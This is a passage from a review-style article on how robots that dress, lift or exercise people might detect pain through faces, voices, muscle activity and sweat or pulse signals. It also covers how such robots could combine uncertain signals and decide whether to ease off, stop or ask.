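A robot that dresses someone or lifts them from a bed may block its own camera's view with its arm, and the person may turn away to look at what it is doing. Seeing part of the face may be enough. When Gkikas and colleagues trained their program on only the bottom-left quarter of the face, it scored 55.67%, almost the same as with the whole face. But their software had located the whole, uncovered face before cropping it. A robot would first have to find a partly hidden face, and would need training on faces covered in many different ways. Dai and colleagues deleted the frames in which their software found no face, but a robot can't ignore those moments while it is moving someone.

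Effort is a harder problem, because someone straining to lift a weak arm also lowers the brow and tightens the eyelids. Some of Bi and colleagues' patients had high face scores throughout a recording despite reporting little pain, often because they were speaking. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) also reports that software often labelled people "sad" or "disgusted" when they were concentrating on a question or thinking of an answer. Rehabilitation exercises involve effort, concentration and often conversation with a therapist, so a detector trained on volunteers sitting with a heated arm is likely to raise many false alarms.

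A detector can also miss pain in people whose faces show little. Some hide pain to get through the exercise or to avoid seeming weak, and others aren't expressive. Bi and colleagues show one patient whose face changed only subtly, though the patient rated the pain 9 before the first injection and 1 after the last. In Dai and colleagues' test of 20 people, the detector found no pain in some of them at any of the four heat levels. A camera can't distinguish a person who hides pain from one who has none, so a robot should never treat a calm face as permission to push harder.

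Comparing each face with the same person's resting face can prevent some errors, such as mistaking brows that are always low for a sign of pain. *Pain in 3D* found that this helped a program rank frames from less to more painful, but helped less with deciding whether a frame showed pain at all. A robot could record the resting face before it touches anyone. That wouldn't help with masking or with effort, which starts at the same moment as the contact.

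### Have robots used it?

No published trial seems to have let a facial pain detector control how hard a robot pushes or pulls on a patient. Dai and colleagues came fairly close by demonstrating such a detector with a humanoid robot for people with frozen shoulder, a condition that makes the joint stiff and painful. The robot shows patients an exercise and asks them to copy it. Because patients move their own arms, the robot would not be pulling on a sore joint if the detector missed a wince.

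*Facial Expression Driven Medical Rehabilitation Robot* (Refat, 2024) describes a prototype for stroke patients that is controlled by facial expressions. The program recognised 97% of expressions in one set of photographs and 87% in another, but Refat left tests with an upper-limb rehabilitation system for future work. Both sets show faces expressing emotions, and the larger one has no category for pain. The robot would have to treat fear, anger or sadness as a sign that it was hurting someone.

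## Can a robot hear pain, or be told about it?

A microphone works even when the person has turned away from the camera or the robot's arm blocks the view of the face. It can pick up involuntary sounds such as gasps, groans, screams and crying. It can also pick up changes in how someone speaks, and words such as "stop" or "that hurts". Words are by far the most reliable of these. Programs recognise a spoken pain rating almost every time, but the best are right about three times in four when they use tone of voice alone, which makes them about as accurate as the face detectors.

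### Gasps, groans and screams

Pain can tighten the throat and chest and push air out of the lungs harder (Lu and Lu, 2026, *Voice-Based Pain Level Classification for Sensor-Assisted Intelligent Care*). The vocal folds then vibrate faster and less regularly, so the voice sounds higher, louder and rougher. Roughness is a harsh, buzzing quality that comes from very rapid changes in loudness. A detector usually turns a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A neural network then classifies the picture much as it would a photograph.

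Lu and Lu trained such a network on 1,085 wordless sounds, which people probably made on request. It classified them as low, moderate or high pain with 55.6% accuracy, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

In *AVPENet*, Naouali and El Othmani (2026) filmed real pain in 215 newborns and in 213 adults who were having wound dressings changed, doing physical therapy or suffering sudden acute pain. Their program chose the correct pain level out of three 64.3% of the time from sound alone and 81.4% of the time from sound and face together. These results need caution because the paper doesn't name the clinics and gives inconsistent counts of adults. The adults also rated their pain every ten seconds, some of them aloud, so the program may have learned from spoken numbers as well as groans.

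Screams are easy to notice but hard to interpret. In *Neurocognitive processing efficiency for discriminating human non-alarm rather than alarm scream calls*, Frühholz, Dietziker and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people to act out screams of pain, fear, anger, joy, pleasure and sadness, plus a loud neutral "ah". Software sorted the 420 recordings into the seven types with 79.8% accuracy, but the same software did no better than chance on laughs, cries and growls. A detector trained on screams may therefore not work on groans. Human listeners found pain screams harder to identify than screams of joy.

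Listeners also mistake happy screams for fearful ones. In *The emotional canvas of human screams*, Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2021) played 30 screams from films, television, online videos and sound libraries to 182 students, who often made this mistake. Length is a clue, since the screams of surprise lasted 0.3 seconds on average and the screams of pain 1.3 seconds. But a robot that waited a second to tell them apart would keep pressing in the meantime, which is much worse than stopping for a happy scream.

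Pain is harder to hear when people stay quiet. *Towards Intelligent Pain Monitoring Systems* notes that older patients sometimes stifle their cries, which is one reason most research on pain sounds has used infants. Pain sounds also differ from person to person. According to *Humans need auditory experience to produce typical volitional nonverbal vocalizations*, when deaf adults make pain sounds on request, the sounds are unusual and listeners struggle to tell what they mean.

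### Changes in ordinary speech

Someone talking to a therapist might reveal pain through their speech without mentioning it. In *What can speech tell us about pain?*, Gonzales, Yao and colleagues (2025) heated the forearms of 25 healthy adults while they spoke, causing pain of about six out of ten. While in pain, participants spoke about 0.3 syllables per second faster and paused less when talking freely for a minute, and their voices were almost 2 decibels quieter when holding a long "ah". Their speech didn't change measurably when they read aloud or recited the days of the week, so a patient in pain might sound normal while counting exercise repetitions.

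Other experiments have found the opposite effect on loudness. *Pain Level Classification from Speech Using GRU-Mixer Architecture with Log-Mel Spectrogram Features* (Alhudhaif, 2025) describes one in which 50 German speakers sustained vowels with a hand in hot water, and their voices rose in pitch and energy at the highest temperature. Whether pain makes a voice louder or quieter may depend on the person or on how bad the pain is. *Leveraging voice biomarkers to quantify chronic pain* reports that researchers still don't agree on which features of the voice matter.

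Much recent work uses one set of recordings, in which 51 young adults read sentences and rated their pain while dipping their hands in icy or warm water. Alhudhaif's program told pain from no pain in 83.9% of clips. Lu and Lu's program sorted clips into three pain levels with 72.7% accuracy, but always answering "low" would have been right for about 60%. Their program missed 28.7% of the high-pain clips and 46.3% of the moderate ones, and took 6 to 22 seconds on a computer costing under $100.

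Both scores are probably too high. The recordings include clips in which people say their pain rating aloud, so a program can score well by learning what the numbers sound like. Alhudhaif also kept whichever version of the program did best on the test clips. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, separated the spoken ratings from the neutral sentences. On neutral sentences from ten people who were not in the training data, the best classifiers they trained scored 66% to 74% at telling pain from no pain, and 45% to 47% at distinguishing three levels of pain.

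A robot would do better to compare a person's voice with an earlier recording of the same person. Li and colleagues gave chatbot-style models two clips of one person reading the same sentence and asked which expressed more pain. Given the audio, the models did no better than chance. When the researchers gave them measurements such as loudness and pitch written out as numbers, the best model chose correctly 89% of the time. The numbers did not bring a similar improvement when the models judged a single recording. A robot could record someone before touching them, although patients don't usually repeat the same sentence during an exercise.

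### What people expect pain to sound like

Medical students learn to find tender places by pressing on a patient's abdomen and watching for a reaction. A "robopatient" is a dummy that reacts to pressure. Nadipineni, Sirithunge and colleagues (2025), in *Auditory—Tactile Congruence for Synthesis of Adaptive Pain Expressions in RoboPatients*, used one to find out which sounds people think fit which pushes.

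Ten men and ten women pressed on a silicone abdomen until they reached a target of 5, 10, 15 or 20 N. A projected face showed more pain as the force rose, and a pain sound played through headphones at the target force. The researchers took the sounds from an online sound-effects library and varied their loudness and pitch. After each press, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the sound suited the force. Each person completed 384 trials, for a total of 7,680.

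Participants agreed with the pairing in just over half of the trials. Loudness and force had the strongest effects on their answers. Pitch mattered much less, although the paper's abstract ranks it first. The choice of recorded voice made no clear difference. People preferred quiet sounds for the lightest press and louder ones from 10 N upwards, after which their preferred loudness levelled off. Seven in ten said they noticed the sound before the face.

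The experiment measured people's expectations, since nobody was in pain. People seem to assume that more force means more pain and that more pain means more noise. *Vocal pain expression augmentation for a robopatient* describes a study in which actors' pain sounds grew louder and higher as they portrayed worse pain. But the real pain in Gonzales and colleagues' experiment made a held vowel quieter. A detector trained on acted sounds, or on listeners' guesses about how much someone hurts, could learn the stereotype and miss people who go quiet.

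### Words

A spoken report needs much less interpretation because it is a form of self-report. The robot has to turn the speech into text and then work out what the speaker wants. The simplest method is to check for a few fixed words, but it would react to "that doesn't hurt" the same way as to "that hurts". A better method sorts whole phrases by meaning, so that "slow down" and "be gentle" lead to the same action.

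Li and colleagues tested seven models that take in sound directly and answer questions about it. When people said their pain rating aloud, the models distinguished pain from no pain with 89% to 99.7% accuracy. On the neutral sentences, they scored about 50%, which is chance. OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85% of the pain-free clips, but for only 6% when given the same sentences as text. A robot that passes a transcript to its language model would avoid most of those false alarms. It would lose the tone of voice, but the tested models weren't using that.

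These were favourable conditions, with healthy young people who had just been asked for a rating and were speaking into a nearby microphone. A patient has to decide to speak up, and some won't because they want to please the therapist or think the pain is part of the treatment.

### Noise, other voices and the robot's own speech

Background noise makes it harder to detect pain from sound. When Naouali and El Othmani added artificial noise to their recordings until the signal was only about three times as powerful as the noise, the average error of their sound-only version rose from 1.5 to 2.3 points on a ten-point scale. The original recordings came from mostly quiet rooms, with a directional microphone about half a metre from the person.

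A robot's motors and gears make noise close to the person. That noise may change when the arm meets resistance, which is when hearing a gasp would matter. No published study appears to have tested pain detection over the sound of a moving robot arm.

A robot listening for words like "hurt" can also pick them up from other people, as when a therapist asks "does that hurt?" Several microphones can estimate the direction a voice is coming from, but this works less well when the therapist is leaning over the patient. The robot's own speech is easier to remove, because the robot can subtract the audio it is playing from what it records. Echoes from the walls make the subtraction imperfect, so a robot that says "it looks like you are in pain" might still mistake its own words for a report of pain.

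### A dressing robot that asks

Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, built a robot that people can tell about pain. A Franka Emika Panda arm pulls a jacket sleeve up a seated person's left arm, from the wrist to the shoulder. The person can report pain by typing to a chatbot. The arm then pauses, and the chatbot asks whether to continue more gently or give up. If the person continues, the arm slows down and the chatbot checks whether that is better. If they ask it to slow down further when it is already at its minimum speed, the robot abandons the task and says it will call for assistance.

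Two healthy members of the research group took part, pretending to be in pain. In two of the three pain trials, the arm slowed to its minimum speed and then stopped, with the sleeve only as far as the elbow. In the other, the user asked for a lower speed before the elbow and again at the shoulder, then said the speed was comfortable, and the robot finished putting the sleeve on. The researchers graphed the arm's speed but didn't list the size of the reductions or the minimum speed.

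In the trial described most fully, the force peaked briefly at about 5 N and then stayed steady while the robot's arm slowed, so slowing down didn't reduce the pull. That may be fine if the pain comes from the arm moving too quickly, but if a tight sleeve is twisting a stiff shoulder, a slower pull at the same force could just prolong the pain.

The robot also monitors force on its own. It treats up to 15 N as normal and 15 to 35 N as a possible snag, and it pauses above 35 N. These thresholds come from 28 trials in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto seven healthy people who held their arms as some stroke patients do. During one snag, the robot paused about 5 milliseconds after the force passed 35 N. Asking the user to free the cloth resolved 25 of 31 serious snags, and the user ended the task in the other six. When the robot tried to free the cloth itself, it succeeded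 in 20 of 23 cases.

In three comparison trials with no monitoring and no chatbot, the force reached between 40 and 60 N, and the user pressed the emergency stop each time.

The study shows that the software works as designed, but not that people in pain would use it. Typing is slow, and it is awkward with one arm in a sleeve. The researchers plan to add speech input, which would help many users but not people who have lost their speech after a stroke.

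### Voice, stop button or squeeze switch

The trials without safeguards were also a small test of a stop button. It worked every time, but people press a button when something has already become unpleasant, and by then the force had passed the level at which the automatic system would have paused.

A button is still faster than a voice command. If saying "stop" and recognising the word take 0.8 seconds, and a button press takes 0.1 seconds to register, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 20 centimetres before it reacted to the word and 2.5 centimetres before it reacted to the button. The person's own reaction time would add to both distances. A button can also trigger the robot's safety system directly, whereas a spoken command has to pass through software that might misrecognise it.

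The button needs a free, working hand. Someone being dressed has one arm in a sleeve, and after a stroke the other may be too weak to press anything. A person with both hands trapped can still shout. They can also say "slower" or "my elbow", whereas the button can only stop the robot.

A person who holds a switch throughout, as in the Magdeburg pain experiments, doesn't have to find it in a panic. Industrial robot operators use similar switches that stop the arm if they either let go or clench, the two common reactions to a fright. Such switches would suit rehabilitation exercises in which one hand is idle, but holding a switch half-pressed for 20 minutes is tiring, and a weak or trembling grip would keep stopping the robot.

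For most patients, a button or held switch wired to the safety stop makes sense, with speech recognition as a second way to stop the robot. The robot should stop on a signal from either one, without asking for confirmation.

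## Can muscle activity and other body signals reveal pain?

When a robot exercises a stiff knee, not every patient will tell it each time the pain reaches the target of three out of ten. Muscle activity may give the robot a more continuous signal, because people involuntarily tighten their muscles when a movement starts to hurt. Physiotherapists call this guarding. Some people with frozen shoulder can have their arm lifted much further under general anaesthesia, when their muscles can't tighten, which suggests that guarding causes much of their stiffness.

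Surface EMG records guarding through the small electrical pulses that muscle fibres produce as they contract. Two electrodes on the skin pick up a voltage that swings above and below zero many times a second. The ordinary average of the readings is close to zero however hard the muscle is working, so programs often use the root mean square (RMS) instead:

RMS = √(average of the squared readings)

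Readings of 3, −4, 5 and −2 microvolts average only 0.5, but their root mean square (RMS) is √13.5, or about 3.7. A stronger contraction gives a larger RMS. The value also depends on where the electrodes sit and how much fat lies under the skin, so the same RMS can come from contractions of different strength in two people.

### Two experiments on stiff knees

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether the pain of bending a stiff joint changes muscle activity. A therapist slowly bent the knees of 12 patients, five times each, while the patients reported their pain. When the pain reached level three, the therapist stopped and held the knee in place for about three seconds. Electrodes recorded two muscles at the front of the thigh, which straighten the knee, and two at the back, which bend it.

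Muscle activity rose slowly during the bend and levelled off during the hold. The front muscles changed the most, which fits guarding because they resist bending. The researchers had expected a sudden burst of activity when the pain became too much, and they attributed the gradual rise to the slow movement. A gradual rise makes detection harder because there is no obvious point at which the pain becomes too much.

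In the second experiment, seven other patients wore a knee exoskeleton, a motorised frame strapped to the leg. The robot bent each knee eight times to the patient's level-three angle and held it there for about five seconds. A program later divided the recordings into 250-millisecond windows, starting every 125 milliseconds. It calculated 12 measurements for each muscle, including the RMS, and classified each window as "pain" or "painless".

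The team compared two standard classifiers, a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups of windows, and a random forest, which classifies each window by a vote among many decision trees.

| Result | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Windows classified correctly | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| Pain windows detected | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| "Pain" answers that were correct | 80.0% | 84.5% |
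| Average angle error | 6.5° | 4.5° |
| Bends with a late detection | 3 of 56 | 4 of 56 |

These figures imply that about four in ten windows were pain windows, so a classifier that always answered "painless" would have been right about 59% of the time. Both classifiers did much better.

The angle error is the difference between the angle at which the program first detected pain and the angle at which the patient reported a three. The program detected pain early in more than nine out of ten bends, so a robot relying on it would have stopped a few degrees too soon. The researchers prefer errors in this direction because stopping early only makes the exercise less effective, while stopping late could injure the knee again. Some early detections may not be errors, since a muscle can tighten before the patient says "three".

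The late detections are more worrying than they look from the averages. In those bends, the program detected pain only after the knee had reached the preset angle, where the robot stopped anyway. Without that limit, the robot would have kept bending the knee, and we can't tell from the experiment how far.

### What the knee detector may have learned

The "pain" windows all came from the hold and the "painless" ones from the bend, so a program could score well partly by detecting that the leg had stopped or that the thigh muscles were stretched. To check for other causes of muscle activity, the researchers put four healthy people through the same procedure. The healthy people's muscle activity changed much less and did not differ consistently between bending and holding.

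That is decent evidence that the signal comes from the patients' stiff knees rather than the routine of the test. It is weaker evidence that the signal is pain, because it could come from the joint straining against stuck tissue, which doesn't happen in a healthy knee. Holding the patients' knees still at a painless angle would have been a better test. The patients understandably never went above level three, so nobody knows how the program would respond to level six.

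The researchers trained a separate program for each patient on six of the eight bends and tested it on the other two. The random forest's accuracy ranged from 81% to 95% across the seven patients. A new patient would have to do several bends and give spoken ratings before the robot could use the method. The experiment also didn't test whether a trained program still works in a later session, after the electrodes have been taken off and put back on.

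The program has not yet controlled a robot. It analyzed recordings, and its filter cleaned each point in the signal using readings from both before and after it, which a live system can't do. Zheng and colleagues plan to combine EMG with the load on the robot's motor, which also rises as the stuck tissue resists.

The patients had fractures and no disease of the nervous system, which matters because muscles can also contract from being stretched. Zheng and colleagues consider this effect negligible at low speed in people like their patients, but it may not be negligible after a stroke. *An Identification Method for Upper Limb Spasticity Based on IDATC* (2026) describes therapists rapidly stretching patients' elbow muscles to trigger spasticity, an involuntary tightening that depends on the speed of the stretch. An EMG detector could easily mistake spasticity for guarding, though this might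 do little harm because slowing down is a sensible response to either.

### Acted pain in the shoulder

The knee patients were supposed to relax while the robot did the work, so any muscle activity was a warning sign. In many other exercises, patients have to move the limb themselves, so their muscles are active even without pain. For *sEMG dataset of simulated pain-related behaviours for robotic orthopaedic shoulder rehabilitation*, Besi, Fava and colleagues (2026) recorded four muscles around the shoulder in 25 healthy people aged 21 to 41 during this kind of exercise. The volunteers held a handle on a UR10e robot arm and moved it along a set path, raising their own arm sideways or forwards, or pulling it back as if rowing.

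The volunteers acted out responses to pain and were not actually in pain. When a researcher gave a spoken cue, the volunteer chose one of three behaviours that the team had selected with a physiotherapist's help: hiking the shoulder towards the ear, suddenly stiffening the arm, or stopping and then slowly starting again, as a patient might when expecting a movement to hurt. The researcher held down a button from the cue until the behaviour ended, and everything recorded during that time counts as "pain".

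A detector trained on these recordings could learn to distinguish a hiked shoulder or a stiffened arm from normal exercise. That would be useful in itself, because therapists watch for shoulder hiking whether or not it hurts. The recordings also include the effort of moving, which the knee study left out.

But a detector couldn't learn from the volunteers what pain does to a muscle, because they tightened their muscles on purpose, probably more abruptly than the knee patients, whose muscle activity rose gradually and involuntarily. The data also don't distinguish pain rated three from pain rated eight. The detector would probably sound an alarm for a patient who hikes the shoulder because the arm is weak, but not for one who keeps moving smoothly despite pain.

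The labels also have problems. The button was pressed while the volunteer was still listening to the cue, so the start of each "pain" stretch is partly normal movement, and the labels don't show which of the three behaviours the person chose. Only about 9% of the exercise time counts as pain, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 91% of the time. Besi and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not be consistent or reliable enough for clinical research. They present it as an initial source for a setting for which they knew of no public dataset.

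### Muscle activity together with resistance

A rise in muscle activity is stronger evidence of pain if the joint also starts to resist movement. *An Optimized Stimulation Control System for Upper Limb Exoskeleton Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* (Ben Abdallah and Bouteraa, 2024) describes an exoskeleton for the elbow and forearm that uses both signals. The robot estimates resistance from the current its motor draws. A spike in current could have many causes, but the researchers treat one that coincides with a muscle contraction as a strong sign of pain.

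Their program uses fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp cut-offs with degrees. With a sharp cut-off at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, a contraction of 6.9 counts as "medium" and 7.1 as "high". In fuzzy logic, both can be partly medium and partly high, and the rules for each category apply in proportion to how well the contraction fits it. The first stage turns four EMG measurements into a degree of contraction. The second combines the contraction with the joint's resistance and the range of movement the patient has already achieved, and produces one of four pain levels. The robot and an attached electrical muscle stimulator then adjust to that level.

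The rules include range of movement because some pain is normal in this kind of treatment. If the patient has met the movement goal before, the rules let the robot continue even through severe pain. That seems risky, because a joint that bent to 90 degrees last week may be swollen today, and severe pain at that angle could be the first sign of the swelling.

An expert wrote the rules, and the researchers tuned them on healthy people, who presumably had no painful joints. They then treated one patient with a fractured forearm, starting two weeks after the plaster came off. The elbow's range grew from about 60 degrees to 85 in the first session and 110 within two weeks, but elbows often loosen after a cast comes off, and there was no comparison patient. The study shows that a robot can act on an estimate of pain. It doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the results cover only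 movement and resistance and don't compare the estimated pain levels with the patient's own ratings.

### Sweat, pulse and pupils

Pain also activates the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. The palms sweat, the heart speeds up and the pupils widen. These changes don't depend on a particular joint or muscle, so in principle one sensor could detect pain from a pinched finger as well as a sore knee.

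Skin conductance responds slowly. In a heat-pain experiment described in *Not seeing or feeling is still believing*, it peaked about 4.5 to 5.3 seconds after the start of the cue or stimulus. A typical response takes about 8 seconds to recover, according to *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*, so a second painful moment may be hard to separate from the first. If a robot bends a knee by 2 degrees per second, the knee will have moved at least 9 degrees further by the time skin conductance peaks, compared with half a degree during a 250-millisecond EMG window. A detector that acted on the start of the rise would avoid only part of this delay.

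In *Pupil dilation evoked by painful electrical stimulation is abolished during pain inhibition* (2025), pupil widening followed the pain people felt more closely than a leg reflex did. Volunteers' pupils widened between half a second and one second after a painful shock. The reflex that pulls the leg away, recorded with EMG, came after about 90 milliseconds. When a distraction reduced the volunteers' pain, their pupils no longer widened, but the reflex stayed the same size.

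A robot can't easily use the pupil, though. It would need a close, steady view of the eye, and the pupil also changes with the lighting, for example when an arm passes in front of a lamp. According to *Modulation of physiological reflexes by pain*, any sensory stimulus except light can widen the pupil.

Heart rate rises only slightly with moderate pain. *Priming of the autonomic nervous system after an experimental human pain model* reports an average rise from 63.0 to 66.5 beats per minute during painful heat. Researchers have therefore looked at heart rate variability, the small differences in time between beats, but the results conflict. Camacho-Navas, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain*, reviewed 89 studies and found that one common measure of variability fell as chronic pain got worse but rose with short-term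 pain in healthy volunteers. Beta-blockers, blood pressure drugs that many of the older people who might use a care robot take, can also suppress the heart's response to pain.

### Effort and fear

In *Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals*, Bosch (2026) had 19 people sit, walk and cycle for eight minutes at a time, once calmly and once under stress. The stress came from a difficult memory task, a small cash reward and an experimenter who frowned at mistakes. Heart rate and activity in the trapezius, a muscle of the neck and shoulder, rose strongly with exercise but did not respond reliably to stress.

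Skin conductance rose with both:

| Activity | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 3.38 | 4.44 |
| Walking | 4.86 | 5.46 |
| Cycling | 5.42 | 6.59 |

On average, a calm person walking had higher skin conductance than a stressed person sitting down. Bosch found that the effects of stress and physical effort added together, so a system that knew how hard someone was working could in principle subtract the effect of effort. The experiment involved no pain, and only 15 people had usable skin conductance data. Still, a rehabilitation robot would probably need to account for effort, because its patients are usually exerting themselves.

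Fear of pain is hard to separate from pain itself because the two have similar effects on the body. In *Multimodal Detection of Pain and Anticipation Anxiety*, Peitzsch, Geary and colleagues (2026) gave healthy volunteers a ten-second countdown before each painful stimulus. They measured skin conductance and pulse during both the countdown and the stimulus, and used the same signals to detect anxiety and pain. Given one ten-second stretch with at least medium pain or anxiety and one with none, their best models scored the first higher more than 88% of the time. That is impressive for such short recordings, but the final data came from only 20 of the 82 people recruited. The team removed everyone whose anxiety ratings never rose above four, partly because they suspected that military volunteers were playing down their fear. The models were also generally better at detecting how strong the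 stimulus was than how much the person said it hurt.

Some evidence suggests that skin conductance can help distinguish pain from other causes of arousal. *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* cites studies in which healthy people's skin conductance rose more during painful heat, cold or pressure than during noise or pictures of people in pain, and tracked their own pain ratings. But a patient watching a machine bend a knee that hurt yesterday may be far more frightened than someone hearing a noise or looking at a picture, so their skin conductance might rise sharply even without pain.

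Some robots need to distinguish pain from fear more than others. A care robot should probably pause for a frightened person as readily as for one in pain, so it doesn't need to tell the two apart. But a knee rehabilitation robot that stopped at every sign of fear might never bend the joint far enough to help.

The Medasense PMD-200, a commercial monitor for unconscious patients, combines pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement into a single score that helps anaesthetists decide how much pain relief to give during surgery. Camacho-Navas and colleagues report that the score was only mildly related to pain in people who were awake, including 20 patients having physiotherapy for a chronic pain condition of the arm. Those physiotherapy sessions are about as close as this research has come to rehabilitation with a robot.

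## What should a robot do when it may be hurting someone?

Signs of pain in a person's face, voice or muscles are uncertain and come late, so a robot that waited until it was sure would go on hurting people. But if it stopped at every possible sign, it could not finish tasks such as washing or dressing someone. The right reaction depends mostly on how long the contact lasts and what would happen to the person if the robot stopped.

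### A bump is over too soon

A transient contact lasts less than half a second, and often much less. When Rustler and colleagues ran a padded robot arm into hanging buckets, each contact lasted 20 to 40 milliseconds. The body doesn't show pain that quickly. Even the reflex that pulls a leg away from a painful shock takes about 90 milliseconds, and facial expressions are slower. In *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease*, healthy people's smiling muscles took an average of about 0.8 seconds to respond to a happy or calm face. A wince at a sudden pinch is probably faster, but it would have to be at least twenty times faster to begin during a 40-millisecond contact.

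The computation also takes time. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that predicts where a person will move next. The system's calculations alone typically took 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer.

Designers therefore have to limit impacts in advance, through the robot's speed, weight and padding. Signs of pain can help only with sustained contact, such as stretching a joint, pulling on a sleeve or washing someone's back. A robot that bends a knee at 2 degrees per second moves it only one degree in half a second, so a sign that comes half a second late is still useful. Signs of pain also matter when a robot traps someone with a force that is below the limit but still hurts them.

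### Eight decisions a second

During a long contact, a detector has many chances to be wrong. The muscle-activity detector that Zheng and colleagues built for stiff knees makes a decision every 125 milliseconds, or about 80 during a painless ten-second movement. If it wrongly signals pain in 10% of them, the robot makes eight needless stops. If the errors were independent, only about one movement in 4,600 would finish without a false alarm.

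An error rate of 10% is realistic. The accuracy figures from the knee study imply false-alarm rates of roughly 11% for one classifier and 17% for the other, although many of those alarms came shortly before the pain reached level three, when the knee probably already hurt a little.

A common remedy is to react only after several alarms in a row. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), which deals with robots that monitor one another's work for faults, gives the arithmetic. If each decision has a false-alarm rate of α and the errors are nearly independent, requiring K alarms in a row cuts the rate to about α^K and adds a delay of at least K − 1 decisions. For the ten-second movement, this gives:

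| Alarms required in a row | Needless stops per movement | Minimum extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | none |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.125 s |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.25 s |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.375 s |

If the robot waited for three alarms in a row, it would stop needlessly about once in 12 movements, which a patient could tolerate. But the average delay is longer than the three-decision minimum, because the detector misses some pain. If it catches 90% of painful windows, three alarms in a row take 3.7 decisions on average, or just under half a second. If it catches only half, they take 14 decisions, or 1.75 seconds.

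The table also underestimates false alarms, because errors in neighbouring windows are not independent. Each of the knee detector's windows shares half its data with the next. In Thumm and colleagues' system, each window shared 49 of its 50 body positions with the one before, so they counted the windows as far fewer independent tests when they calculated how often their system fails.

False alarms can share a cause even when their windows don't overlap. Someone who strains for two seconds may trigger 16 in a row. If one false alarm raises the chance of another in the next window from 10% to 60%, the eight false alarms come in about three bursts. Requiring three in a row then still leaves about one needless stop per movement, more than ten times the figure in the table. False alarms from Dai and colleagues' face detector also came in bursts, since requiring five consecutive frames classified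 as painful removed only a third of them.

### Combining signals

More readings from the same sensor don't help much if they all go wrong together. A different kind of signal may help, provided that it goes wrong for different reasons. Imagine three detectors, for face, voice and muscle activity, each of which catches 80% of pain and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the result depends heavily on the rule that combines them:

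| The robot reacts when | Pain detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| any one detector signals pain | 99% | 27% |
| at least two signal pain | 90% | 3% |
| all three signal pain | 51% | 0.1% |

Reacting when any one of the three detectors signals pain reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Requiring all three to agree does the opposite, and would miss half of all pain. A majority vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single detector, but it works badly when a sensor can't take a reading. If the robot's arm blocks the camera and the person is silent, a simple vote treats both as evidence that nothing hurts.

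A weighted probability works better here. The robot starts with the odds that the contact hurts, then multiplies them by how many times as often each detector's reading occurs with pain as without it. In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 10 = 8, and a working detector that stays quiet multiplies them by 20 ÷ 90, or about 0.22. Suppose one moment in 20 is painful, so the odds start at 1 to 19. One alarm and two quiet detectors then give a 2% probability of pain. One alarm with the other two detectors not working gives 30%, and two alarms with one quiet detector give 43%.

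The robot also needs a probability at which to act, and this depends on the cost of each error:

act if probability of pain > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing someone's pain is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should act once the probability that it is hurting someone reaches 10%. It would then react in the second and third cases but not the first.

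This calculation again assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Emotion Recognition through Dirichlet Parameterization* (2026), which is about emotions rather than pain, notes that combining separate detectors' decisions can miss correlations between the signals. A patient straining to lift a weak arm may grimace, grunt and tense up at once without being in pain. In the example, those three alarms would put the probability of pain at 96%.

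Extra signals also add little if they come from the same source. In *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data*, adding a thermal version of the face video gave an accuracy of up to 75.7%, and adding a depth version gave up to 75.5%, both slightly lower than with the ordinary video alone. Software had generated both versions, so they probably contained little new information. Combining sound and video of the same person is more promising, since Naouali and El Othmani's program did much better with both than with sound alone.

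A spoken "stop" or a press of the button should bypass all of this.

### Choosing a response

A robot can react to a possible sign of pain without abandoning the task. Easing off by a few newtons disrupts the task so little that a robot can do it on weak evidence. Slowing down also causes little disruption and gives the robot and the person more time to react, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the force, as the dressing trials by Rafiq and colleagues showed. Stopping can leave a trapped hand under load, and withdrawing helps only if the robot moves in the right direction. Withdrawing also shows the person that the robot has registered the touch, as Babayeva and colleagues point out.

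The best reaction depends on the task. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a controller that lets engineers select the reaction for each application in a settings file. The arm can freeze, give way in the direction of the push, or go limp. The robot then waits until a push of more than 10 N starts its recovery, so the person doesn't have to type commands. The designer would have to make sure that someone struggling to get free couldn't restart the robot by accident.

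Asking the person can reveal things the sensors can't detect, such as whether they are in pain or merely startled. The robot should ease off before it asks, because nobody should have to answer questions while something hurts. If the person doesn't answer, the robot should assume the contact hurts.

The robot can also call on someone else, but human supervisors miss things too. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes dancers improvising with robot arms while a colleague stood by with a red stop button. In one recording, an arm reached its highest point and then swung quickly towards a dancer's legs. The operator pressed the button and the robot froze, but she said afterwards that she hadn't been sure she had pressed it properly. She had also worried about interrupting a dancer who was having a great time. She had been watching closely with her hand over the button, and a nurse with several patients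 can't give a robot that much attention. *Somatic Safety* suggests practising with the button beforehand.

### When stopping is dangerous

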